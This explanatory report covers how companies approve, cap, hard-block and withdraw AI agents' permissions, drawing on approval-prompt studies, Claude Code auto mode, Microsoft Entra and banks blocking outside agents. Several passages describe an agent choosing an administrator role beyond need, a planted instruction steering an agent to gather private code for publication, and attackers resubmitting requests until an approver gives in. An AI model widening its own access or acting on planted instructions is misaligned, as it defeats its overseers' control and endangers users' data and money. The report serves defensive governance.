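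Yan's task was easier than Anthropic's in two ways. More than a third of the actions went too far, so participants had reason to stay alert, and the session ended after 18 actions. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many good ones. But Yan's task was harder in another way, because participants judged mild excesses that some people would welcome, while Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands. The two rates therefore can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that a clear description and a short session help reviewers.

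Even then, participants let through about 40% of the actions that went too far. In a second group, a model handled the safe actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46.1% of those seven. An automated reviewer can therefore flag every excessive action and still prevent only about half of them if the user makes the final decision.

Asking less often didn't help by itself. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and could choose to allow an action, ask about it or never allow it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, and the prompts they saw depended on their own rules, so the groups aren't fully comparable.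 But the result counts against the idea that people will judge well if they see fewer prompts. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a company can't rely on its approvers' own reports to find out how well they are doing.

Human approval is therefore of some use. People are poor at spotting a rare dangerous command in a stream of technical prompts, particularly when they want to get on with their work. They do better, though still not well, when they can see the consequences of a few actions.

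### Requests that a system's owner reviews

A system's owner reviews requests under different conditions from those in either experiment. In the shop's two-stage approval, the payments manager might see only a few requests a month. The manager knows what the refund group can do, has days to answer and isn't waiting for the agent to finish a task. None of these studies measured how many dangerous requests such a person catches, and neither 13.6% nor 59.6% is a fair estimate. The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but those users were judging their own projects and didn't need to understand another team's agent.

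The classifier's 89% doesn't apply to access requests either. Auto mode compares a specific command with what the user asked for in that session, but a request for permission to issue refunds for 90 days covers payments nobody has asked for yet. A company that wants a model to screen access requests would have to test it on them, including ones an attacker has written to sound reasonable.

Other findings probably carry over, because they concern how people review things rather than what a command looks like. If the payments manager starts receiving fifty requests a day, they are likely to pay less attention to each one. The name "Customer refunds" is about as uninformative as "setup.py". The manager may also make the classifier's mistake about consent by treating last month's approval for one agent as a reason to approve a broader request from another. A security reviewer who reads code carefully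 might still approve a request for access with little scrutiny.

Approving a dangerous access request can also do more damage than approving a single dangerous command, because the grant covers every later payment as well as the first. A catch rate that is acceptable for single commands may therefore be too low for grants.

A company can test its own approvers with Anthropic's method. The shop's security team could submit a fake request for the stock-counting agent to join the refund group, make sure that any approval has no effect, and see whether the manager refuses. With only a few requests a month, the shop would need a long time to get a reliable refusal rate. But even one approval of a fake request would be good reason to check what the approval screen shows.

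## What should decide whether a block is lifted?

An approver who sees only a package name and a one-line justification has to guess. To decide well, they need to know how much harm the permission could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, whether the agent needs the permission, and who is asking and with what authority. They also need to know how the agent has done on similar tasks, where it will work, and how narrowly software can limit the permission.

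### The evidence to ask for

The possible harm depends on what the permission allows. If the refund group can send any amount to any card, the approver has to consider a $9,000 payment to a stranger, even though the head of customer service may be thinking of small refunds. The approver should ask the system's owner for the largest payment the permission allows, how many payments the agent could make in a day, and how soon someone would notice a problem. With a limit of $50 per refund, 100 refunds a day and a weekly check of the accounts, the shop could lose $35,000 before anyone looked. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, adds that failures do more damage when an agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, or when important business processes depend on it.

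Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be rescheduled, with one that emails people outside the company. It also warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. The shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but the customer may refuse. The approver should ask how the shop would notice a mistake, who would reverse it, how long that would take, and whether anyone has ever tried.

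The effects of reading data can be irreversible too. A company can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it can't take back its customers' addresses once an outsider has them.

The best evidence of need is work that the block has held up. The shop can count the agent's notes and measure how long customers wait for their money. A log of blocked attempts is weaker evidence, because agents often try to use more access than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 544-scenario test in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

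The approver should also ask whether the problem could be solved another way. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that deploy agents, an agent suits a task with a clear goal but no fixed sequence of steps. If the shop refunds every parcel that the courier records as lost, an ordinary program can make those payments, and a customer's email cannot cause it to make others.

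A requester whose identity is genuine may still have no right to grant the permission. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they hold themselves. For example, a head of customer service who can't issue refunds can't authorise an agent to issue them, so the payments manager has to decide. The approver should confirm the requester's authority with the owner of the target system, not with the requester. AI developers can seldom check with the owners of systems their customers want to test, so they rely on evidence such as business registrations and professional certificates.

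The same limit should apply when one agent calls another. The World Economic Forum recommends that the called agent use only the permissions that both agents hold. Otherwise, the shop's stock-counting agent could trigger a refund by asking the customer-service agent for one.

An agent's record is useful only if it comes from similar work. The shop's agent may have looked up 50,000 orders without a mistake, but that is little evidence that it can spot a false claim about a broken vase. The shop would learn more by letting the agent propose refunds for a while and comparing its proposals with what staff decide. The approver should ask how many cases the comparison covered, how the shop chose them, what went wrong in each failure and which version of the agent the shop tested. The World Economic Forum wants test evidence tied to a specific configuration, so a new model or tool would require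 new evidence.

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose giving each agent a trust score from 0 to 1 based on how well it has kept to its rules. Older good behaviour gradually counts for less. If the score falls too low, the software can remove some of the agent's permissions or send its work to a second agent for checking. They call the score a practical signal and "not a security guarantee", and they report no tests of it. Such a score is a better reason to tighten access than to loosen it, because a malicious email can still mislead an agent with a perfect record.

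The environment affects both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. A permission is riskier on the live payment system than on a test copy, and riskier for an agent that reads messages from strangers. According to IMDA, a company called Stability Solutions runs 26 agents with broad access to its internal information. But it gave its first agent for outsiders a separate, selected set of information, and employees vetted outsiders' messages before the agent received them. An approver should ask for a list of everything the agent reads and who can write to each source. If the request is for a test system, they should check that the system holds no real customer data and isn't connected to the live one.

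Narrow enforcement means software outside the agent limits how the agent can use the permission. IMDA gives the example of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that runs its payroll with an agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists which employees' records the agent can use and the most it can transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The shop could set its payment system to accept refunds of up to $50, once per order, and only to the card that paid. IMDA recommends testing such restrictions by attempting actions they should prevent, so the approver could ask to see the system reject a $51 refund.

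These criteria shouldn't all be weighed the same way. If the requester has no authority over the target, the request should fail however useful the permission would be. A good record also shouldn't make up for a possible loss that the company couldn't survive. The most valuable question is probably whether the permission can be enforced narrowly, because narrow limits can change the answers to the other questions. For example, a $50 limit reduces the possible harm, and allowing payments only to the original card removes most of the reward for tricking the agent.

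### A simple test

An approver can combine several of these criteria by comparing the benefit of a permission with the loss it is likely to cause. For a single action, the approver should release the block if

benefit > p × (1 − c) × H + review cost

where p is the chance of an error, c is the share of errors that someone catches or reverses in time, and H is the harm from an error that nobody catches. If the agent will use the permission repeatedly, the expected loss for one action has to be multiplied by the number of actions.

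Suppose the shop's agent would issue 2,000 refunds a month and save $6,000 of staff time. It makes an error in 0.5% of refunds, or ten a month, and staff catch or reverse half of these errors. If the remaining five cost $40 each on average, the shop loses $200 a month to errors, which is less than it saves, so it should grant the permission. If they cost $4,000 each, it loses $20,000 and should refuse.

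The shop can change either figure. It could pay staff $30 an hour to review every refund, which might take one minute each and catch half of the errors that would otherwise get through. Or it could cap the agent's refunds at $50 and have staff keep handling the 10% of refunds that are larger. All these figures are invented, and the calculation counts only the money the agent pays out.

| Arrangement | Staff time saved | Expected loss | Review cost | Net result per month |
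|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost $40 on average | $6,000 | $200 | $0 | $5,800 gain |
| Errors cost $4,000 on average | $6,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $14,000 loss |
| Errors cost $4,000, staff review every refund | $6,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 loss |
| Refunds capped at $50 | $5,400 | At most $225 | $0 | At least $5,175 gain |

In this example, reviewing every refund helps but still leaves the shop worse off than refusing the request. The cap on each refund makes the permission worth granting, at a cost of $600 in staff time. But it doesn't limit the monthly total, so the shop should also cap what the agent can pay out in a day.

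If the shop's staff already lose $150 a month through wrong refunds, an agent that loses $200 a month is only $50 worse. An approver who compares the agent with a perfect clerk will refuse permissions that would do no extra harm.

The approver may not know the agent's error rate, p, but can work out the rate at which the permission would stop saving money. If each error costs $40 and there are no reviews, the shop breaks even when the agent gets 15% of refunds wrong. If each error costs $4,000, it breaks even at 0.15%. The approver can be fairly confident that a tested agent's error rate is below 15%, but would need much better evidence to believe it is below 0.15%.

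### Where the test fails

A permission with a low average loss can still risk a disastrous one. Suppose each refund carries a one in ten million chance of an error that exposes the shop's main bank account and costs it $5 million. At 2,000 refunds a month, the expected loss is $1,000 a month, so the permission still passes the test. But the shop would lose nothing in almost every month, and a single error could bankrupt it. The shop should therefore decide separately on the largest loss it could survive, and refuse or narrow any permission that could lead to a larger one.

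Many errors can also happen together. The World Economic Forum notes that a company's agents may share one underlying model, so a single flaw can affect all of them. Even if the average loss is the same as it would be with unrelated errors, a company that can absorb five bad refunds a month may not be able to absorb 2,000 in an afternoon.

The chance of an error may also be impossible to measure. As a rough statistical rule, if an agent makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is probably below 3 divided by n. The shop could therefore show a rate below 0.5% with 600 error-free refunds, which would take about nine days. Showing a rate below one in a million would require three million error-free refunds, which would take 125 years.

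Even those trials would measure only ordinary use. An attacker looks for an email that works, so the error rate under attack may be very different from the rate in testing. Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that an attacker who gets instructions to the agent controls every tool it uses and every input. An approver can do the same by setting p to 1 and working out what the remaining limits would prevent. With a cap of $50 per refund and 100 refunds a day, the attacker gets at most $5,000 a day. Without a cap, the only limit might be the account balance.

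The test also ignores harm to people who don't share the benefit. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop keeps the money and the customer loses it, so an agent that refused every claim would score very well. Similarly, an employer saves time when an agent sorts applications, but a wrong rejection harms a good candidate, who may never learn of it. IMDA describes how X0PA, which sells recruitment software, keeps human approval at shortlisting and final selection.

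An approver can add these people's losses to H. This is better than leaving them out, but a large enough saving for the company would still outweigh a serious harm to someone who had no say. When a permission affects outsiders, the company should also set a minimum standard for how it treats them, such as having a person reconsider any refusal on request.

### A fixed table

A company with hundreds of agents can't do this calculation for every action. Podala Narasimha proposes a table for agents that manage Kubernetes, based on what a tool does and where the agent uses it. Staging is a test copy of the live system, which is called production.

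| Kind of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read information) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change or do a trial run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews a drafted change before it takes effect |
| Act (change something) | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destroy (delete something) | Approval | Approval | Denied |

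The table covers potential harm, reversibility and environment. It is quick to apply, and an engineer can predict the answer before asking. It leaves out the agent's need for the action and the agent's past performance, so an agent with a year of faultless restarts gets the same answer as a new one.

Agents can read data automatically everywhere, even though live systems often hold private data. To protect that data, Podala Narasimha relies on tools that remove passwords and personal data from their output before the agent sees it, and on network rules that restrict where the agent can send anything. A company that copied the table without those protections would give its agents too much freedom.

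The "propose" row is the most useful part for the shop. Podala Narasimha recommends that every tool that changes something have a counterpart that only proposes the change. The customer-service agent could fill in the refund form for a clerk to submit, which would be faster than writing a note. The proposals would also build up the record that an approver needs before letting the agent pay refunds alone.

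Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's framework, used a similar method for its own IT help desk. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. A reviewer audits a sample of the automatic decisions every two weeks.

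Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but IMDA's account gives no error rates. The table also depends on sound judgment about each action, and the company's score for password resets looks too generous. It treats them as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can lock the account again without being able to take back what the impostor has read.

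### A price for added authority

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes using a budget to limit an agent's access beyond the small set of permissions it starts with. The agent can borrow other permissions from a larger set that its owner chose in advance. Each minute of borrowing uses up some of the budget, which refills over time. When the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed. A security team also rules out some combinations of permissions, however much budget the agent has.

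The price depends on how powerful the borrowed permissions are and how close the session is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send data out. Ignoring an extra charge for repeated requests,

price per minute = total power of borrowed permissions ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination present)

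Suppose a coding agent reads public bug reports, which are untrusted input. It already has one of the three properties, so borrowing permission to read code costs 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, a way to send data out, so reading and writing together cost 4 ÷ (1 − 2/3), or 12 units a minute. The agent can't also buy access to sensitive data, because it would then have all three properties.

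The agent has to repair a failing build. It could borrow read and write access for 20 minutes, for 240 units. Or it could borrow read access for six minutes to find the fault, add write access for six more, and then return both, for a total of 93 units. The second stage uses 14 units a minute instead of 12 because of the charge for repeated requests. This second plan also cuts the time the agent can change code from 20 minutes to six.

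In another example, an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories, after which its remaining allowance is too small for a ninth. The system then combines the remaining requests into a single question for the owner, who sees that an agent meant to be summarising bug reports is asking for access to 22 private repositories. The ceiling prevents the agent from publishing anything, even after it loses access to the private code, because the session still counts as having seen sensitive data.

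Both examples come from a short simulation whose settings the researchers chose to illustrate the idea, so they explain the arithmetic but aren't evidence that the approach works. Nobody yet knows whether an AI model that sees these prices will choose the cheaper plan. The ceiling and the budget don't depend on the model's cooperation, as long as the agent has no other way to get access and the sensitive data is labelled correctly.

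The budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but not the damage it does in that time, and an agent can leak a file in seconds. If misuse of an authority can't be undone, the paper therefore recommends putting that authority under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use. For refunds, the shop would do better with a budget in dollars, which measures the possible loss directly.

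Under the price scheme, if an agent keeps borrowing the same permission, the system also suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. According to the paper, frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission, but not that the agent can safely keep it permanently.

### Permissions computed from the task

Noyan's system determines an agent's permissions from a description of its task. The agent gets a permission only if its department is allowed to hold it, a model predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with another permission. High-risk permissions require a more confident prediction than low-risk ones.

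The experiment used 600 invented office tasks, which an AI model had labelled with the fewest permissions each needed. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, did the same test after seeing six examples. With the same confidence thresholds, the two made different mistakes:

| Model | Tasks given a permission they didn't need | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
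|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a permission they need, and at least 90% of the permissions granted should be necessary, averaged across the types of permission. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings tested. A company that used either model would still need a person to handle many requests.

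A better model might not fix this. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the small model's excess grants, and Noyan attributes most of the remaining errors to permissions so broad that they cover both safe and dangerous uses. Replacing the model's decision about external email with a fixed list improved accuracy and reduced the share of tasks that lost a needed permission from 21% to 18%. For the shop, splitting "issue refunds" into two permissions, one for small refunds to the original card and one for all other refunds, would probably help more than a more capable reviewer.

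The rules against combining certain permissions changed nothing while the small model was working. When Noyan simulated an attacker who bypassed the model, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions in three of the six departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks there. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the forbidden pair. Checking the rule only when an agent tries to use both would avoid most of these blocks, but Noyan hasn't tested that.

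This method estimates need well but doesn't assess whether the task is a good idea. If an attacker can change the task description, the model will grant whatever the new description requires. The shop could use it for tasks that its own staff write, but not for tasks that arrive in customers' emails.

### An authorisation file

The World Economic Forum proposes a written file for each deployment of an agent, which it calls an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The file records:

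- the agent's purpose and limits
- the workflow, data and systems involved
- what it may do, and which actions need a check
- how software enforces those limits
- the test results required before release
- incidents and changes
- who approved it, and when they must review it

For each action with serious consequences, a register lists why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check applies, who approves it, and where to send disputes. The shop's entry for refunds might record that customers might not return money refunded by mistake, that refunds over $50 need the payments manager's approval, and that the finance director settles disagreements.

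The company starts the agent with little authority and sets in advance what evidence would justify more. The World Economic Forum calls these thresholds promotion gates. The shop could let the agent issue refunds of up to $20 at first, then raise the limit to $50 after 600 refunds with fewer than three errors. Setting the threshold beforehand makes it harder for a busy team to decide later that seven errors were acceptable. The person who owns the deployment and the person who answers for its risk must both approve the design before anyone builds it.

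The file is the only method with room for all seven criteria. Its weakness is that companies must set the hard numbers themselves, including the error threshold, for which it suggests no value. The World Economic Forum also reports no comparison of companies that use the file with companies that don't. Filling it in would take too much time to be worthwhile for small requests. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency, so that agents at lower levels get a quick review and those at higher levels get more scrutiny and testing.

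A company can combine these methods. The shop could use a file to decide whether its agent should issue refunds at all, and a simple table to decide which refunds need a clerk. Ordinary software can already do both. Prices and task-based permissions are better suited to agents whose work changes from hour to hour, but they need more testing before a company relies on them to protect anything valuable.

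### Official guidance on human approval

Singapore's guidance is the most specific. The government launched it on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends human approval for several kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
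- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

The shop's $50 limit seems consistent with IMDA's guidance. Although this list, read literally, would require a person to approve even a $2 refund, IMDA elsewhere describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The list starts with the type of action and the cost-benefit test starts with the expected loss, so each can correct the other. The list draws attention to irreversible actions whose expected loss looks small, and the test shows where approval would cost more than it could save.

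IMDA also recommends short approval requests that state the risk, and suggests asking approvers to justify high-risk decisions in writing. If the approver can't be reached, or the agent attempts something that no policy covers, the software should deny the action. To check that approval still works, companies can track how often people reject requests and how quickly they answer. These figures are more informative if companies also plant dangerous requests to see whether people reject them.

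In the United States, NIST is still working out its position. Booth and colleagues' February draft consists mostly of questions. One, as the law firm Hogan Lovells summarises it in *Shaping the future of AI security*, is how to maintain accountability for agents' actions when a person has approved them. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November 10 talk on NIST's next steps.

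Fisher and Galluzzo, who helped write the draft, published a post on August 27 about agents and access. A commentary on the post from the privacy company Captain Compliance, *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, recommends matching each grant to the business task and reserving human approval for rare, high-impact steps to avoid approval fatigue. The commentary mixes the company's own advice with NIST's, so it isn't a reliable guide to what NIST will recommend.

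Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including by overriding or stopping them. It is mainly about whether people can understand a system and intervene, and it doesn't list which of an agent's actions need approval beforehand. The World Economic Forum suggests that companies use parts of the authorisation file as evidence that they comply. The Act counts many recruitment systems as high-risk, so an employer whose agent sorts applications would have to plan for oversight. An agent that refunds online orders would probably fall outside that category, so the shop would set its own approval rules.

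## Which blocks should no request be able to lift?

The shop might reasonably let its customer-service agent issue refunds of up to $50, but it shouldn't let the agent change that limit, however good the agent's record or long the queue of unpaid refunds. A hard block prevents the approver from granting permission to change it.

### The case for hard blocks

An agent that can change permissions could widen its own access. If the shop's agent could edit the payment system's settings, it could change or remove the cap on each refund, the daily total and the end date of its grant. The approver couldn't estimate the possible harm, because approving this permission would mean approving every permission the agent might later give itself. The agent could also widen its access by mistake, as when Claude chose an administrator role for a task that needed only read access.

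Other permissions are too dangerous to grant because a single error could ruin the company or permanently harm someone else. If nobody can narrow such a permission, it should stay blocked, however much evidence there is that the agent needs it.

Approvers also make mistakes, and a normal request route lets people try again, whereas no number of requests can lift a hard block. Suppose an approver refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and an attacker who has misled an agent gets it to ask ten times. If each attempt has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an approver who spots the first may refuse the rest, or the attacker may learn from each refusal what to write next. The 90% figure is also generous for a tired approver, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused.

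A hard block refuses good requests as well as bad ones. This usually matters less for an agent than for a person, because a person can still do what the agent can't. If the shop needs a higher refund limit, the payments manager can change it in a minute. Hard blocks therefore suit powerful actions that are rare and can wait for someone to come to work, but not actions the agent needs to take every few minutes at night.

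### Entra's forbidden roles and permissions

A company that uses Microsoft Entra can't lift some of Entra's blocks on agents, because Microsoft decides what they cover. Microsoft publishes a list of the directory roles an agent can hold. The list excludes Global Administrator (which controls almost everything in a company's Entra system), Privileged Role Administrator (which hands out roles) and User Administrator (which manages people's accounts).

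Agents also can't hold custom roles, which a company defines itself, or join groups to which a company can assign roles. Otherwise, a company could use a custom role or one of these groups to give an agent a forbidden power. The shop's refund group is an ordinary security group, so the agent can join it.

For API permissions, Microsoft names some that agents can't have, including these four:

| Forbidden permission | What it allows |
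|---|---|
| Application.ReadWrite.All | Managing every application |
| RoleManagement.ReadWrite.All | Control over roles and other critical settings |
| User.ReadWrite.All | Full control of every user account |
| Directory.AccessAsUser.All | Using the directory with the signed-in user's access |

Microsoft's explanation is that many powerful functions in Entra "assume a human administrator with careful intent". An agent works quickly and at scale, and one with these powers could delete users or change security settings across the company. Microsoft also wants to reduce the risk that an agent uses its access to gain more access. The second reason is the better argument for a hard block on managing roles, because an agent that could assign roles could undo the company's other decisions about its access.

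The forbidden permissions mostly concern control over the whole company. In Microsoft's example, an administrator can let an agent that draws organisation charts read every employee's profile, but can't let it edit them all. An agent can also read one person's email if that person agrees. At the shop, an agent that prepares for new employees' first day could fill in the details of their accounts, but an administrator would have to create the accounts.

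Approvers still have to be careful with what Microsoft allows. Microsoft describes the roles open to agents as lower-privileged, but its list has more than 80 entries, including Billing Administrator and Exchange Administrator, which gives control of a company's email. Compass Security reported in June 2026 that when it tried to give an agent 1,041 permissions, Entra blocked 97 of them.

Microsoft says the list of allowed roles and permissions "will evolve over time", but doesn't say what would lead it to add or remove an entry. A role that no agent can hold today could become available next year. If the shop never wants an agent to have a particular role, it should also ban that role in its own policy.

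The lists also have different defaults. Microsoft lists the roles that agents may have, so a new role is presumably off limits until Microsoft adds it. For API permissions, the list covers those that agents may not have, which presumably leaves a new permission available until Microsoft blocks it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default favours Microsoft's approach to roles.

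### Hard denies in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, a user can lift many blocks by asking for the action specifically, but cannot lift hard denies. Anthropic gives the example of sending code or secrets, such as passwords, to an outside destination, which the classifier is "designed to never approve". If a developer at the shop tells the agent to send the checkout code to an outside website, the classifier should refuse despite the specific request.

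Leaks are a sensible choice for a hard block because nobody can reverse them. Anthropic's severity scale gives the leak of a company's entire source code the maximum score of 10.

Customers can add hard denies in Claude Code's settings, including ones that apply even when someone in their organisation requests the action. The shop could forbid the agent from copying the customer database, no matter which employee asks. Without such a rule, an employee's specific request might be enough to authorise the copying.

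The hard deny limits what the agent can do under automated review, but a developer who still wants the blocked action can switch out of auto mode or run the command personally. The hard deny is still useful because it stops the agent from leaking data after misreading a request, and the developer has to take a deliberate step to get around it.

It is better for developers to run the command themselves than to switch the agent's mode. Running it themselves makes one exception and leaves the agent's limits unchanged. A developer who switches modes may forget to switch back, and if they chose the mode that skips permission checks, the agent's later actions also go unreviewed.

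Because the classifier can fail to recognise a forbidden action, a company with data it must not lose should also use a fixed limit, such as a sandbox without internet access.

### JPMorgan's refusal to admit outside agents

Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks other companies' agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. The bank's own customers want to use these agents. On October 13, 2026, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank wouldn't let "just any outside agent" in, because the risk to clients and the bank was too great.

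JPMorgan's block may be incomplete. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said it blocks some services that let agents move money with a customer's login. A JPMorgan spokesperson told Hong that the bank stops such agents when it detects them, but it is unclear how many it misses.

Customers can still let open banking providers share their account data with other apps. For example, Meta's personal agent, Muse, uses the provider Plaid to read balances, transactions and investment holdings. An agent with only this access could advise a customer to move some savings, but the customer would have to make the transfer.

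Banks have a serious safety reason to block outside agents, because an agent that has a customer's password can usually do whatever the customer can do online, including send money. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that many banks can't tell whether an agent's activity in an account follows the customer's instructions, and that some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act on their own. These details come from unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify them. Mills reports that Morgan Stanley has also begun blocking outside agents, though the bank said it hadn't observed rogue agents on its platforms.

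Hong also mentions a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records. The campaign is a reason for banks to improve their security, but weak evidence about assistants that customers choose for themselves.

It is also unclear who would pay for an agent's mistake. JPMorgan's executives said that customers could be liable if an agent with their login did something they didn't want. No US federal law fully settles how developers, companies and users should share responsibility, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a report on the banks' restrictions by the Chinese news agency 财联社. Banks have good reason to be cautious, because they might have to argue with thousands of customers over lost money.

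JPMorgan has a commercial reason too. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Much of that money stays put because customers rarely shop around. US current accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%, according to the Chinese report. A customer with $10,000 would earn $10 a year at the lower rate and at least $330 at the higher ones, and an agent could make the switch without the customer having to do anything. Wells Fargo's chief executive dismissed the worry as completely overblown, since customers can already move their money online.

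JPMorgan may also want customers to use its own agent. Dimon said the bank was "building tools" to protect customers, and EconoTimes reports that it is working on a safer way to support agents' access. Neither report shows that JPMorgan will build an agent. But Charles Schwab, a large broker that blocks unauthorised outside agents, already promotes its own assistant.

A commercial motive doesn't make the safety reason false. But if JPMorgan eventually lets its own agent make payments within limits, it should consider an outside agent that accepts the same limits and can prove its identity. If it refused, its safety reason would be much less convincing.

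### The workaround objection

If a company blocks something people want an agent to do, they may find another way to allow it, and that way may be more dangerous. Most banks require people to log in themselves, but Mills told CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that in many cases customers give their password to an agent the bank hasn't vetted.

This defeats much of the purpose of the block. A customer who only wanted help with a budget has given the agent the power to send money, and the login looks ordinary to the bank.

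Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers toward skipping the checks entirely. Auto mode still blocked some actions, with at least one denial in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, but engineers no longer had to answer a prompt for every routine command.

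The banks' experience is weaker evidence for the objection than it appears. Mills reports that several banks restricted outside agents because of concerns about this kind of access, so the restrictions can't have caused the earlier password sharing. Many banks also already offered a read-only route. Some customers may not have known about it. Others may have wanted an agent that could pay bills, and a supported route prevents workarounds only if it does most of what people want.

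An agent can be useful to a customer without being able to send their money elsewhere. In August, the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to its investment platform. The assistants can analyse a portfolio and place trades, but the customer has to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. Schwab plans a more limited connection that would let outside models read balances and investment research but not transfer money.

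The objection is therefore a reason to offer a supported route alongside a hard block rather than to lift the block. An administrator who can't give an agent a forbidden Entra role might be tempted to let it use their own account. The organisation should instead give the agent a quick way to propose changes for the administrator to make, and treat sharing the account as a breach of policy. If the administrator takes three days to act on each proposal, people will probably share the account anyway.

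### Permanent and conditional refusals

A refusal should be permanent if the permission would let the agent change its own limits, approve its own requests or alter the records people use to check on it. Better test results wouldn't change this, because the company would have to rely on the agent to preserve the controls on it. A refusal should also be permanent if no legitimate user needs the action, which is why Anthropic prohibits extortion in every tier of its verification programme.

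A company should keep a hard block on any action that could cause losses it couldn't survive, or irreversible harm to outsiders, for as long as nobody can narrow the permission. If new software can limit the loss, the company should treat the narrower permission as a new request, as the shop could with capped refunds.

Anyone who refuses a request because evidence or a control is missing should say what would change the answer. Suppose the customer-service team asks to raise the agent's refund limit to $200. The payments manager could refuse until the payment system can restrict larger refunds to the original card and the agent has met an error threshold on smaller ones. The manager could also promise to review the decision in March. The team then knows what to work on and has less reason to try to get around the limit or send the same request every week.

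JPMorgan's refusal should probably come with conditions for lifting it. The bank objects to unidentified agents using customers' passwords, and other companies are already working on parts of that problem. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer-service company, are developing a standard called Poppy, through which a personal agent would identify itself to a company and get the customer's permission. Bank of America's chief executive wants a person involved in authorising payments. JPMorgan could say it will reconsider once agents can identify themselves, customers can approve each payment with the bank directly, and it is clear who pays for mistakes. Several banking executives told Mills they recognise the need for a middle ground.

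Neither the agent nor the person who wants the permission should be able to change a hard block. The approvers who handle ordinary requests shouldn't be able to either, because a persuasive request could then lift it. At the shop, a change could require the agreement of both the finance director, who answers for the losses, and the head of security. They should decide when no request is waiting, and change the rule for every agent it covers instead of waiving it for one. If a blocked task becomes urgent in the meantime, a member of staff can do it.

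Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of delaying a sensitive change by a day would also help here, since it gives someone time to notice a decision made under pressure. Adding a hard block needs none of these precautions. If the payments manager discovers that refunds can go to any card, they should be able to block such refunds at once and explain afterwards.

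## How is a grant limited, watched and withdrawn?

The payments manager who lets the shop's agent issue refunds of up to $50 bases that decision on what the agent does and can access that day. Three months later, the agent may run on a new model, read new sources and hold several more permissions from other approvers. An end date prompts someone to review the refund permission, but a lot can go wrong before then.

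### How permissions accumulate

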